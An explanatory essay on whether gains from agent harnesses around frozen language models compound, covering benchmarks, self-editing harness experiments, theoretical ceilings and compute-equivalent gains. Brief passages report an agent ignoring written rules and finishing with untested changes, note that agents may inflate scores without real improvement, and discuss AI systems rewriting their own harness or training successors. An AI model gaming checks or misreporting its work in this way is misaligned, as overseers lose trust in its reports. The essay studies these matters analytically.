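# Agent harness improvements: compounding gains or one-time multipliers?

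## What an agent harness is and what compounding would mean

An agent harness is the software around a language model that lets it carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The harness assembles the text the model reads, runs the commands the model outputs, records what happened and ends the work. Many papers call it a "scaffold". The best-known harnesses belong to programming assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic writes in its glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

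The model inside an agent is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights slowly and at great cost, and they don't change until somebody trains the model again. Given some text, the model computes a continuation. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out that a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. It can write a request to run a command, but the harness has to run it. The harness is ordinary code and text, which a programmer or an AI that writes code can change in an afternoon.

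If a better harness gets more work out of the same model, and the model can help improve the harness, each improvement might help produce the next, so the gains would compound. Or each improvement might give a fixed boost that the next round of training makes redundant.

An agent harness operates while an AI system is working, unlike an evaluation harness, which gives the system tasks and grades the results afterwards. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) sets four conditions for an agent harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that let the model perceive and change its surroundings; active management of the text the model receives; and at least one control that does not depend on the model's compliance. A script that accepts the model's report of success without checking it fails the last condition.

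### One task through the loop

Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests", the example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The mechanics below follow Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's harness.

The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools with the arguments each one takes, a note on the current folder and on what the agent may write to, and finally the programmer's sentence. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call. Here it returns a call to run the test suite. The harness runs the tests, adds the call and the error output to the prompt, and sends the whole, longer prompt back. The model retains nothing from the first call, but the error is now part of its input, so its next tool calls can search for the relevant file, read it, edit it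 and run the tests again. The harness repeats the same loop for each call.

The prompt grows with every trip, and a model can take in only so many tokens (word fragments) at once, a limit called the context window. When a Codex session passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, which is called compaction. This can lose details, so Claude Code also keeps notes in files, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own memory file at the start of each session. Neither the shortened history nor the notes change the model's weights.

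In the simplest design, the loop ends when the model sends a message with no tool call, whether or not the tests pass. A stricter harness runs a check first and sends the model back to work if the check fails. *h1* (2026), a system for proving theorems, starts another round when a proof is rejected, carrying over the working file and the feedback. With the same model, simple loops of this kind differed several-fold in how many problems they solved and at what cost, even though they look alike in outline. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the same six-phase cycle in Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenClaw, so most of the room for improvement must be in the details of each step.

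### How to tell whether a change helped

Developers test such changes on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a grading rule. Two common ones are SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. SWE-bench Verified consists of reported bugs from popular Python projects, and a fix counts if the failing tests now pass and no other test breaks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, such as building the Linux kernel from source. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an evaluation of "an agent" grades the harness and the model working together, and Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, argues that a reported model score actually measures the model plus its harness.

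To separate the harness's effect from the model's, researchers use a frozen model, keeping its weights fixed and varying only the harness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) did so across 35 successive releases of a coding agent. The comparison is still not quite neutral, because some models, the same paper notes, were reportedly trained for particular harnesses. Such a model may do worse in even a good new harness because it is unfamiliar.

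An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so scores are averages. The share of tasks solved in one attempt is pass@1, and the share solved at least once in *k* attempts is pass@k. If each attempt at a task independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.75 and three attempts, that is about 98%. The chance that all three succeed, written pass^k, is only 42%. Two agents with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. If an agent with a pass@1 of 50% has an even chance on every task, its pass@10 is 99.9%. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@10 is still 50%.

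The choice of tasks also matters. Someone who tries fifty harness edits on the same twenty tasks and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck and for quirks of those tasks. Held-out tasks, which play no part in the search for improvements, guard against this but not against flawed tasks, which are common in benchmarks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) cites a May 2026 revision of Terminal-Bench that fixed 28 of its 89 tasks.

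### The parts of a harness

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide a harness into four parts: context and memory, control of the loop, tools, and checking and recovery. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) describes two finer divisions, one with seven subsystems and one with seven layers, but four parts are enough to show what an improvement looks like.

Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, also put a frozen Gemini 3.8 Flash into a bare 142-line harness with a limit of 12 turns and had other Gemini models propose edits to the harness, one part at a time. They kept an edit only if it also held up on separate validation tasks. The original harness solved 2 of 40 held-out bug-fixing tasks, and the edited one solved 16.

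The edit to context and memory produced much of the improvement. In the original harness, the agent spent most of its 12 turns re-reading large files. The new code kept only the beginning and end of any output older than two turns, and added a line showing the turn number and the edits so far. Accuracy on the development and validation tasks rose fivefold, and token use fell.

Control of the loop covers limiting turns, detecting repetition and handing subtasks to other agents. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a small model, running on a local machine, that asked for a directory listing and failed because the path contained a space. It then sent the identical command 273 times, each failure adding 113 tokens to the prompt, until the context window was full. A harness called Mingbird disabled the repeated call and later reset the context from 7,033 tokens to 2,237, and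 the model finished the task. Edits to these controls can also look better in development than they are. When Shah and Kathrotia's system raised the turn limit from 12 to 18, accuracy jumped on the twelve development tasks but dropped on the eight validation tasks, so the system rejected the edit. Both sets are so small that either change could be due to chance.

The surviving tool edit showed files one window at a time, shortened long command output, and blocked the "finish" command if the agent had changed nothing. Gu cites an earlier and better-known case, the research harness SWE-agent, where redesigning the tool interface alone substantially raised SWE-bench accuracy with the model fixed.

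The edit to checking stopped the model from exiting until the changed files compiled and a test run succeeded. This check has to be code, because written rules failed in the same experiment. Another version of the harness only added such rules, the first of which forbade finishing with an empty or untested change. The model kept doing it, and on one of the two projects the share of unverified exits rose from 15% to 30%.

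The difference between two solved tasks and sixteen is too large to be chance, but the starting point was very low. By the start of 2026, the best agents solved over 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a related set of tasks. Much of the eightfold gain therefore comes from removing obstacles that no mature harness would contain, so it is poor evidence of how much a good harness can still improve.

Two further devices can be added to the four parts. One is search over several attempts, which means running the agent many times and picking the best result. This is a form of test-time scaling, or using more computation when attempting a task. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) distinguishes a sequential form, in which the model keeps revising, from a parallel form, in which a verifier chooses among candidates. The parallel form can score no higher than pass@k, because the verifier can pick a correct answer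 only if one of the attempts produced it, and how close it gets depends on how well the verifier chooses. In *SWE-World* (2026), choosing among eight attempts with a verifier that predicts a test report for each candidate raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two older verifiers reached about 59.5%. NVIDIA's model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gained only 1.1 points on that benchmark by judging three of its own attempts. Shah and Kathrotia's bare harness gained nothing from three attempts, because the context overflowed in the same way each time.

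The other device is a team of agents. An engineer at Anthropic asked both a single agent and a team to build a program for making retro video games. In the team, a planner wrote the specification, a generator built the program, and an evaluator clicked through it and filed bugs. Only the team's program produced games that responded to the controls. The team also cost more than twenty times as much, and the engineer did not report how the single agent would have done with twenty times the budget. Other studies in this literature also lack an equal-budget comparison, which matters because extra agents and extra attempts both improve performance by using more computation.

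### Four questions about one gain

"Do harness improvements compound?" combines several questions that need different experiments. To distinguish them, we can use an invented example with 100 held-out tasks, an old model and a newer one, and two improvements to a plain harness: a required test run before the agent stops, and a better file viewer.

| Harness | Tasks solved, old model | Tasks solved, new model |
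|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 | 70 |
| With forced test run | 50 | 70 |
| With file viewer | 47 | 76 |
| With both | 55 | 76 |

The gain on a frozen model, taken from the old model's column, is ten tasks for the test run and seven for the viewer.

Improvements stack when several together give more than the best of them alone. Here they do, giving 55 together against 50 for the best alone, though the combined gain is less than the sum of the separate gains. Parts of real harnesses can also depend on each other. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) took apart an evolved harness for a model with 9 billion weights and found that its ledger alone left the score within noise of the bare model's. Someone testing only the ledger would have discarded it, but together with a file of learned lessons it raised the score by 0.092 on held-out tasks.

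A gain persists if it is still there when the same harness is used with a stronger model. The viewer's gain persists, but the test run's does not. Shah and Kathrotia's edited harness kept its advantage when it was moved unchanged to the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, where it solved 15 of the 40 held-out tasks, against 4 for the original harness.

In the example, the test run stops helping because the new model has learned to run the tests unprompted. This is absorption, in which a later model learns during training to do unaided what earlier models needed the harness for. The Anthropic engineer reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as its context filled, so the harness had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with handover notes. Opus 4.5 mostly lacked the habit, and the engineer deleted that code. Practitioners already talk this way; McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution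 of the Agent Harness*, writes of models absorbing the harness into their weights. A gain can also disappear without absorption, for instance because the new model formats its tool calls differently and doesn't work well with the old code.

Absorption is often discussed as the "bitter lesson", after the computer scientist Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Drawing on seventy years of AI research, Sutton argued that building in human knowledge helps in the short run, but that general methods that use more computation as it gets cheaper eventually win by a large margin. Whether a harness counts as this kind of built-in knowledge is disputed.

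An improvement compounds if it makes the agent better at making the next one. The table doesn't measure this, because every number in it counts tasks solved. A test would have the old model propose changes to the harness twice with the same budget, once working from the plain harness and once from the improved one. If it finds edits worth three more tasks both times, the improvement was a one-time multiplier. It raised performance once but didn't speed up later gains, even though it stacked and part of it persisted. If the model instead finds edits worth six more tasks when working from the improved harness, the gain has compounded for one round, and a further round would have to show whether that continues.

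A score that rises round after round does not show that gains are compounding either, because an improver that never gets better can keep raising the score as long as easy faults remain. An AI that rewrites its own harness, as several systems now do, may therefore be producing a series of one-time multipliers.

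## What theory says about improving the software around a fixed model

Whether harness improvements run out depends on how each round's gain compares with the gain before it. If the first round adds 10 points on a scale with no upper limit, and each later round adds ρ times as much as the previous one, the total gain after *n* rounds is 10 × (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(*n*−1)).

| ρ | First three gains | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 20 rounds |
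|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5 | just under 20 | just under 20 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4 | about 260 | about 1,867 |

If each gain is ρ times the previous one, the total stays finite for any ρ below 1, however long the process runs, but it can still be large. With a first gain of 10, the total never passes 20 at ρ = 0.5 or 100 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1 the total grows steadily, and above 1 its growth accelerates.

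In practice, gains vary in size, and ρ would change over time. ρ also combines two effects. A better harness may make the agent better at finding the next improvement, but the easy improvements get used up. If the improved agent can test twice as many edits a day, but useful edits have become four times rarer, ρ is 0.5. There is some compounding, because the agent tests edits faster than before, but the gains still die out.

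In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) builds this trade-off into a model of AI research and development as a whole. The model's "reproduction number" is χ*a*/σ, where *a* is how strongly a gain in capability raises the productivity of further research, χ is the share of that increase that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The returns parameter in economic takeoff models plays a similar role.

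The speed of progress is not enough to tell whether a system's reproduction number is above or below 1. In Burtsev's basic model, more compute or more researchers make everything faster without changing that number, and crossing 1 looks at first like ordinary acceleration. The number can also fall back below 1. In one version, σ equals 2/(1 − *x*), where *x* is the progress made towards the limit of the current research approach. If χ*a* stayed at 5, the reproduction number would be 2.5 at the start, 1.25 halfway and 0.5 at 80% of the distance. Burtsev's loop includes training new models, so his threshold does not apply to a fixed model, but feedback competes with difficulty in the same way when the model is fixed.

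### Why a score out of 100 cannot settle the question

Developers usually report harness gains as increases in the share of benchmark tasks solved, which cannot exceed 100%. If an agent starts at zero and halves its failures each round, it scores 50%, then 75%, then 87.5%. The gains in percentage points are 50, 25 and 12.5, which is the recurrence with ρ = 0.5 and looks like saturation. But every round removed half of the remaining failures, so ρ is 1 when gains are measured as the fraction of failures removed.

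On a third scale, the same agent's gains over the same rounds grow. Suppose a user needs ten such tasks done in a row, each succeeding independently, and a single failure ruins the job. The chance of finishing is 0.1% after the first round, 5.6% after the second, 26% after the third and 52% after the fourth.

None of these scales is right for every purpose, so a flattening benchmark curve is weak evidence that improvement is running out. It is also weak evidence that improvement is continuing, since the tasks left over at 87.5% are probably harder than the ones already solved. Burtsev avoids the cap by measuring the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become at a fixed standard of performance. Each halving of cost then counts equally, and the measure has no maximum. It can't include tasks that the earlier agent could not do at any price, because they have no starting cost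 to compare with.

### The stationarity dichotomy

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026), by three researchers at the software company OnCorps, is the most direct theoretical treatment of frozen models. It considers an agent that repeatedly revises a draft of a program. Each draft has a quality *V* between 0 and 1, and round *t* raises the expected quality by at least η_*t*. Since quality cannot exceed 1, the gains can total at most 1 − *V*(*z*₀), where *z*₀ is the first draft. If the first draft has quality 0.4, only 0.6 remains to be gained, and at most six rounds can each add 0.1. If the rounds continue forever, the guaranteed gains must shrink towards zero.

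The theorem would also hold for a student revising for an exam. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues use it to ask what would have to change for the gains not to shrink, and they answer with a "stationarity dichotomy". If the set of edits the agent can reach stays fixed, and quality therefore has a fixed ceiling, the gains shrink to zero. If the set keeps growing fast enough that every round raises quality by at least some constant amount, quality eventually exceeds any limit. The second case requires a measure of quality with no maximum, so it cannot happen on the original theorem's 0-to-1 scale.

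Some patterns of gains fall between these two cases. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit. It reaches only about 7.5 after a thousand rounds and 14.4 after a million. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues write that a harness whose reach expands while its gains shrink "still levels off". On an uncapped scale, that is true only if the gains shrink quickly enough. Such slow growth would be hard to tell from a plateau in practice, but diminishing returns alone do not prove that there is a ceiling.

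For an agent that rewrites its own harness, they split the system into frozen weights *W* and changeable code *C*. They assume that rewriting *C* can enlarge the set of reachable edits without changing *W*, but that no harness the model can construct will exceed a maximum quality, *V*\*(*W*). They compare this to a craftsman whose hands stay the same while the workshop improves. Sharper tools extend what the hands can do, but only up to a point.

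The system therefore levels off at or below *V*\*(*W*), and going higher requires changing the weights or the architecture. Progress up to that point need not be smooth. For example, an agent stuck on a test that fails at random might write a small script to isolate it. In every later round, the agent can use the script to check patches it couldn't check before, so its progress may jump. For this reason, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues want safety audits to track changes to the harness as well as to the model.

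The result also applies to groups of agents. If *k* agents with frozen models each propose an answer and a perfect judge picks the best, the group's ceiling equals that of its best member. Adding agents helps the group reach that ceiling sooner but does not raise it. A majority vote can do better than the best member, provided that fewer than half of the agents fail on any given task. In the paper's measurements, however, agents from the same model family tended to fail together.

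The proof defines the ceiling in this result as the highest quality an agent reaches on any single task. Suppose one agent solves only the first 50 of 100 tasks and another solves only the last 50. Each solves some tasks perfectly, so each has a ceiling of 1, and so does the pair. But choosing the better answer to each task raises the average score from 50% to 100%. The theorem therefore does not rule out solving more tasks by adding agents, and it is consistent with findings such as *SWE-World*'s, where choosing among eight attempts raised the benchmark score by 13 points.

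The proof checker Lean verified the algebra of all these results and refuted one of the authors' conjectures, that picking the best answer could beat the best agent's ceiling. But Lean cannot verify that the assumptions describe real agents, and the conclusion about *W* depends heavily on those assumptions. The claim that going higher requires new weights nearly restates the assumption that *V*\*(*W*) exists.

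Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested neither assumption. They proposed, but did not run, an experiment to test whether a harness can extend an agent's reach. It would give one frozen model a series of harnesses: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that lets the agent write tools and keep them for later rounds. It would record the gain per round and pass@*k* for each harness. If pass@*k* stayed flat across the series, these harnesses would not be extending the agent's reach.

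### How firm is the ceiling?

The theorem assumes that quality has a fixed maximum, which suits some jobs better than others. Once a bug fix passes every test, it can't score any higher. But the number of transactions a program handles per second has no obvious maximum, and the theorem doesn't apply without one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still expect plateaus in such cases because an agent overfits to a fixed set of tests, the remaining errors get harder to fix, and the agent may learn to inflate the score without improving the program. They don't prove any of this, and inflating the score would make the measurement unreliable rather than limit the agent.

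*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) derives a performance ceiling in a different way. In its model, an agent with one fixed purpose learns only from experience that is relevant to that purpose and that the agent can distinguish. Its performance at that purpose has a finite maximum, even with unlimited computing power. The maximum changes if the purpose changes or the agent learns to draw new distinctions. An agent that writes harder tests for itself might therefore change its own maximum, but it would then be improving at a different task from the one it started with.

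A more serious difficulty is that weights may not limit an agent at all. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected a frozen language model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory. He made it imitate a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. The memory held 15 prompts, one for each state of the machine. On every cycle, a few lines of code fetched the current prompt and inserted the symbol at the current position on the machine's tape. The model's reply specified what to write there, which way to move and which prompt to use next, and the code saved all this in memory. Only a finite number of inputs could occur, so Schuurmans could check that the model answered each one correctly.

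The surrounding code did some of this work by parsing the model's replies. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proves that a language model can simulate a universal Turing machine without that help, if it can generate text without limit.

With enough memory and time, then, a frozen model can compute anything that any computer can. In principle, its memory could hold the program and weights of a stronger model, which it would run one step at a time. But this would be extremely slow. A person also wrote Schuurmans's 15 prompts, whereas *V*\*(*W*) covers only harnesses that the model can construct itself. If the ceiling exists, it comes from what the model can discover and what somebody will pay to run. Both could shift without any change to the weights, for instance if computing became cheaper.

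Ordinary agents use memory more modestly, to store lessons. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), the model's action depends on the current situation and on what the harness retrieves from a store of skills. The agent's behavior changes as the store changes, even though the weights stay fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 in a similar design that turns feedback on each episode into written rules. Agents with and without memory began at the same level, but those with memory improved as the rules accumulated, while the others stayed flat. Each model also beat its own baseline when it read the rules the other had collected.

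A frozen model can keep learning in a useful sense, but its rising scores are not evidence of compounding, because the new information came from outside feedback.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) argues that storing examples for a frozen model to consult is an inefficient way to learn. Suppose an agent must learn how to combine any two concepts in a field. A frozen model gets a pair right if it has stored the right answer. For other pairs, it uses the stored examples as a guide and succeeds less often. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, and a model that succeeds on 60% of the pairs it hasn't stored needs about 3,700 stored examples to reach 90% overall. With 200 concepts, it needs about 14,900. A learner that can update its weights may find the underlying rule, and the number of examples it needs then depends on how complicated the rule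 is rather than on the number of pairs.

Xu and colleagues emphasize that the result is conditional. If the model can infer the rule from a few examples in its prompt, or if somebody writes the rule down in its memory, its success on unfamiliar pairs may already reach 90%, and the disadvantage vanishes. Stronger models are presumably better at this, so the gap matters most for specialized knowledge missing from their training. Xu and colleagues also call the frozen agent a permanent novice, because it starts every session with the same weights and loses what it has learned if the store is removed. That is true, but it matters little to a user who never removes the store. It matters more for persistence and absorption, since the lessons stay in the harness until somebody trains them into a model.

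Finally, a harness may include tools for training models. An agent with enough computing power and permission to use it could train its own successor, and *V*\*(*W*) would no longer apply, because *W* would have changed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues discuss SEAL, a 2025 system in which a model writes its own training data and is then updated on it. As these updates accumulate, however, the model gets worse at earlier tasks.

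An inadequate harness can also stall training. *MemRSI* (2026) alternates between training a model to manage an agent's memory and revising the harness that gives the model feedback. As the model improves, its mistakes change, and a feedback rule chosen in advance no longer fits them. Once training under one rule stops producing gains, further progress requires a new rule. A limit derived for frozen weights is therefore of little use for predicting what a developer can achieve by changing both the weights and the harness.

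### Three kinds of error

Even if a ceiling exists, an agent may stop improving well below it. Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, use standard learning theory to separate the possible causes. They study personal assistants that adapt to a user's preferences through changes to the harness alone, and divide the gap between the assistant and an ideal one into three parts:

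gap = approximation error + generalization error + optimization error

Approximation error is the error that remains even with the best possible harness of a given kind. Generalization error arises because feedback is limited, so the harness that fits it best is not the one that works best. Optimization error arises when the updating procedure fails to find the harness that best fits the feedback. Suppose the ideal assistant never violates a preference, the best harness made only of written notes does so 10% of the time, the notes that best fit the feedback do so 18% of the time, and the notes the assistant ends up with do so 30% of the time. The three errors are then 10, 8 and 12 percentage points. More feedback would reduce generalization error and a better updating procedure would reduce optimization error, but only a different kind of harness would reduce approximation error.

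Gan and colleagues tested this with a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 in a simulated set of phone apps. Stating a preference in the prompt worked for easy ones, such as "sign text messages with my first name," where violations fell from 100% to zero. It was much less effective for preferences that required calculation or inference from past behavior. For those preferences, the team also tried code that rejected a bad attempt and made the model retry, and code that did the necessary calculation or record-keeping.

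| Preference | Violations when stated in the prompt | When code rejects bad attempts | When code does the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| End each message with a checksum of its length | 50% | 38% | 17% |
| Pay with the user's habitual card | 78% | 39% | 0% |
| Note the running total paid to each person | 44% | 0% | 0% |

Their theorem offers an explanation. It assumes that text in the prompt can only change the mixture of behaviors the model already has, whereas code can change the actions themselves and so produce behavior outside that mixture. If the ideal behavior lies outside the mixture, no prompt can produce it. This supports the view that changing the harness can extend what a frozen model reliably does. However, the researchers chose the difficult preferences because stating them had failed, and they allowed extra attempts in some conditions. They also barred the model from running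 its own code, whereas an ordinary coding agent could calculate a checksum with one line of Python.

For generalization error, Gan and colleagues varied the length of the assistant's memory. With no notes, the violation rate was about 77%. With ten notes it fell to 20%, and with 20 to 150 notes it rose again to between 25% and 27%, although every note concerned a relevant preference. Their mathematical account is that more notes cover more preferences but leave less evidence for each. With *d* preferences, *L* notes, and *n* pieces of feedback that are each correct with probability ½ + γ, the expected excess violation rate is at most

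max(0, *d* − *L*)/*d* + *L* · exp(−2γ²⌊*n*/*L*⌋)

For example, with eight preferences and 200 pieces of feedback that are right 80% of the time, the upper bound is about 0.50 for four notes, 0.09 for eight and 0.27 for ten. For 16 notes it exceeds 1, which makes it uninformative. A rising upper bound does not prove that performance gets worse. The experiment also did not really test this mechanism, because the longer memories reused notes from a fixed pool, so the evidence was not split among the extra lines. Length and repetition may have distracted the model instead.

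For optimization error, Gan and colleagues compared four ways of updating the harness over 24 interactions. The assistant violated 88% of applicable preferences when it had no memory and 7% when it was given all the preferences, correctly stated. The two best methods ended near 48% and made nearly all of their progress in the first six interactions. Part of the gap between 48% and 7% was unavoidable, because the feedback on two of the five preferences identified what was wrong but didn't give the required wording. If all five had applied equally often, an assistant that followed only the other three would still have had a 40% violation rate. But missing information probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a simpler method that received complete corrections still ended at about 78%.

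Their theorem shows how an updating procedure can settle while a gap remains. If the procedure would alter even the best harness, for example by turning one complaint into a general rule the user never wanted, repeating it does not remove the error. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) gives a similar lower limit for agents that persistently add harmful lessons to memory, and distinguishes accepting every lesson from testing each one first. By contrast, *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (2026) derives a "no-regret" guarantee for frozen models, meaning the average shortfall against the best policy in a comparison set tends to zero. The guarantee holds only if the agent's reflections are reliable enough. Whether a procedure stalls therefore depends a good deal on how well it filters its own changes. Shah and Kathrotia's system, for example, rejected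 edits that failed on separate validation tasks.

None of this rules out compounding. To prove that the error persists, Gan and colleagues assume that each update brings different starting harnesses closer together on average, so any head start fades. With compounding, an agent with a better harness would pull further ahead. The earlier test for compounding, which starts the same model with a plain and an improved harness, would show which happens.

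## Harness gains expressed as training compute

Ten points on a mathematics benchmark and ten points on a quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. To compare such gains, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts them into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers can usually raise a score by training with more compute, so any other improvement can be expressed as the extra training compute that would have raised the score equally.

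They call this measure the compute-equivalent gain, and calculating it takes four steps:

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the improvement.
2. Measure the score *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ at which a model without the improvement would score *p*\*.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

If a calculator raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and models of the same family need five times the training compute to reach 50% without it, the calculator's gain is 5. This definition assumes that developers split training compute optimally between a larger model and more training text.

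Davidson and colleagues drew their estimates from other people's papers and ran no experiments. They looked for small models that beat larger ones thanks to some improvement, and divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. This gives a lower bound, because the small model might also have beaten an even larger one. Where they found no such pair, they sometimes drew a line through the scores of a few models without the improvement and read *C*′ off the line.

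### Toolformer against GPT-3

One of their cases is Toolformer, a model from Meta. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) made it by teaching GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. They had GPT-J insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict. Then they trained GPT-J on the text with those calls included.

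The table compares it with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights and no tools.

| Benchmark | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Questions about dates (DATESET) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

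GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, just over 20 times the roughly 1.5 × 10²² used for GPT-J. Davidson and colleagues therefore put Toolformer's gain above 20 for facts, arithmetic and dates. On general question answering, Toolformer trailed GPT-3 but beat OPT, another large model with about seven times Toolformer's training compute, so the gain there is above 7. On questions in other languages, Toolformer did not consistently beat plain GPT-J, so the gain is about 1.

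This kind of lower bound is crude. With its tools off, Toolformer scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on the arithmetic problems, because training on examples of tool calls had improved its arithmetic. By the same rule, that training alone has a gain above 20, even though turning on the calculator nearly tripled the score.

GPT-3 did worse on the date questions than the much smaller GPT-J, since a model can't learn today's date from old text. If extra training compute doesn't raise a score at all, the gain from giving the model a calendar can't be expressed as an amount of compute.

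GPT-3's training was also inefficient. It used 300 billion tokens of text, but a training run of that size should have used about 1.1 trillion, by a rule of thumb that Davidson and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper. A model with a better balance between its size and its training text would have matched GPT-3 with less compute, so the factor of 20 is probably too high for the benchmarks where scale does help.

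### How many of the estimates concern harnesses

Davidson and colleagues examined fourteen techniques for improving a model after its main training. They estimated that most of the gains were equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20. Preparing the model to use a technique is done once and typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it. Epoch AI, which took part in the study, gives a typical range of 5 to 30 in its summary. These figures are for models from 2023 or earlier, on benchmarks current at the time.

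| Improvement | Changes weights? | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Computation per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | No | over 26 on one collection of language tests, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | No | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches | No | over 10 on programming | none | about 80 times |
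| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Yes | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Toolformer | Yes | 1 to over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| WebGPT, trained to use a browser | Yes | over 13 on question answering | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Training on cleaned scientific text | Yes | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT, trained on human preferences | Yes | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

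Only three of these estimates are for a frozen model, and two of those cover only the wording of the prompt. The third is for LATS, the only agent harness with an estimate. Davidson and colleagues had too little data to estimate the gains from two other search methods. For many agents the calculation makes no sense, because a model without a harness can't browse the web or play Minecraft, however much compute went into training it. The largest gain, InstructGPT's, comes from training and was measured by what people prefer, which the training aimed to improve.

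The verifier is only partly a harness improvement. Choosing among answers is a harness function, but this verifier is a specially trained copy of the model. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which reports the original experiment, found no benefit when the training set was small. The figure of 26 comes from the largest training set, which had 7,500 problems.

So the well-known claim that such techniques are worth 5 to 20 times more training compute is mostly about additional training that takes little compute. The evidence it offers about harnesses depends heavily on LATS.

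### What the gains cost at run time

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) has the model write five candidate programs for each exercise in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and runs them against tests the model also wrote. It then builds on the most promising candidate, using notes on what went wrong, for up to eight rounds. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* that GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% of the exercises this way, against 80.1% for GPT-4 on its own. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 used ten times as much as GPT-3.5, which gives LATS its gain of more than 10.

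One estimate is that LATS used 80 times as much computation as a single answer, because it ran eight rounds with five candidates per round and two model calls per candidate. Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024), in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, recounted and got about 168 times, which LATS's creators confirmed. Under efficient training, a model with ten times the training compute is only about three times as large, so it needs about three times as much computation to run. If that held for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 with LATS used roughly 25 to 50 times as much computation per exercise as GPT-4, which it narrowly beat.

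The verifier's figures are more reliable because the sizes of both models are known. The small model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier read them all, which together took 200 times the compute of one answer from the small model. The larger model needed 26 times as much compute per answer as the small one, so the small model with its verifier still used nearly eight times as much compute per problem as the larger model it outperformed.

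Whether the harness saves compute overall depends on how often people use the model. The larger model took about 3 × 10²³ more operations to train. At 200 tokens per answer and two operations per weight for each token, the small model could attempt roughly 600 million problems before the extra compute needed to run it exceeded that difference. A developer who wants to show that something is possible therefore needs far less compute with a harness than with a new training run, but a service with hundreds of millions of users may need less with the larger model.

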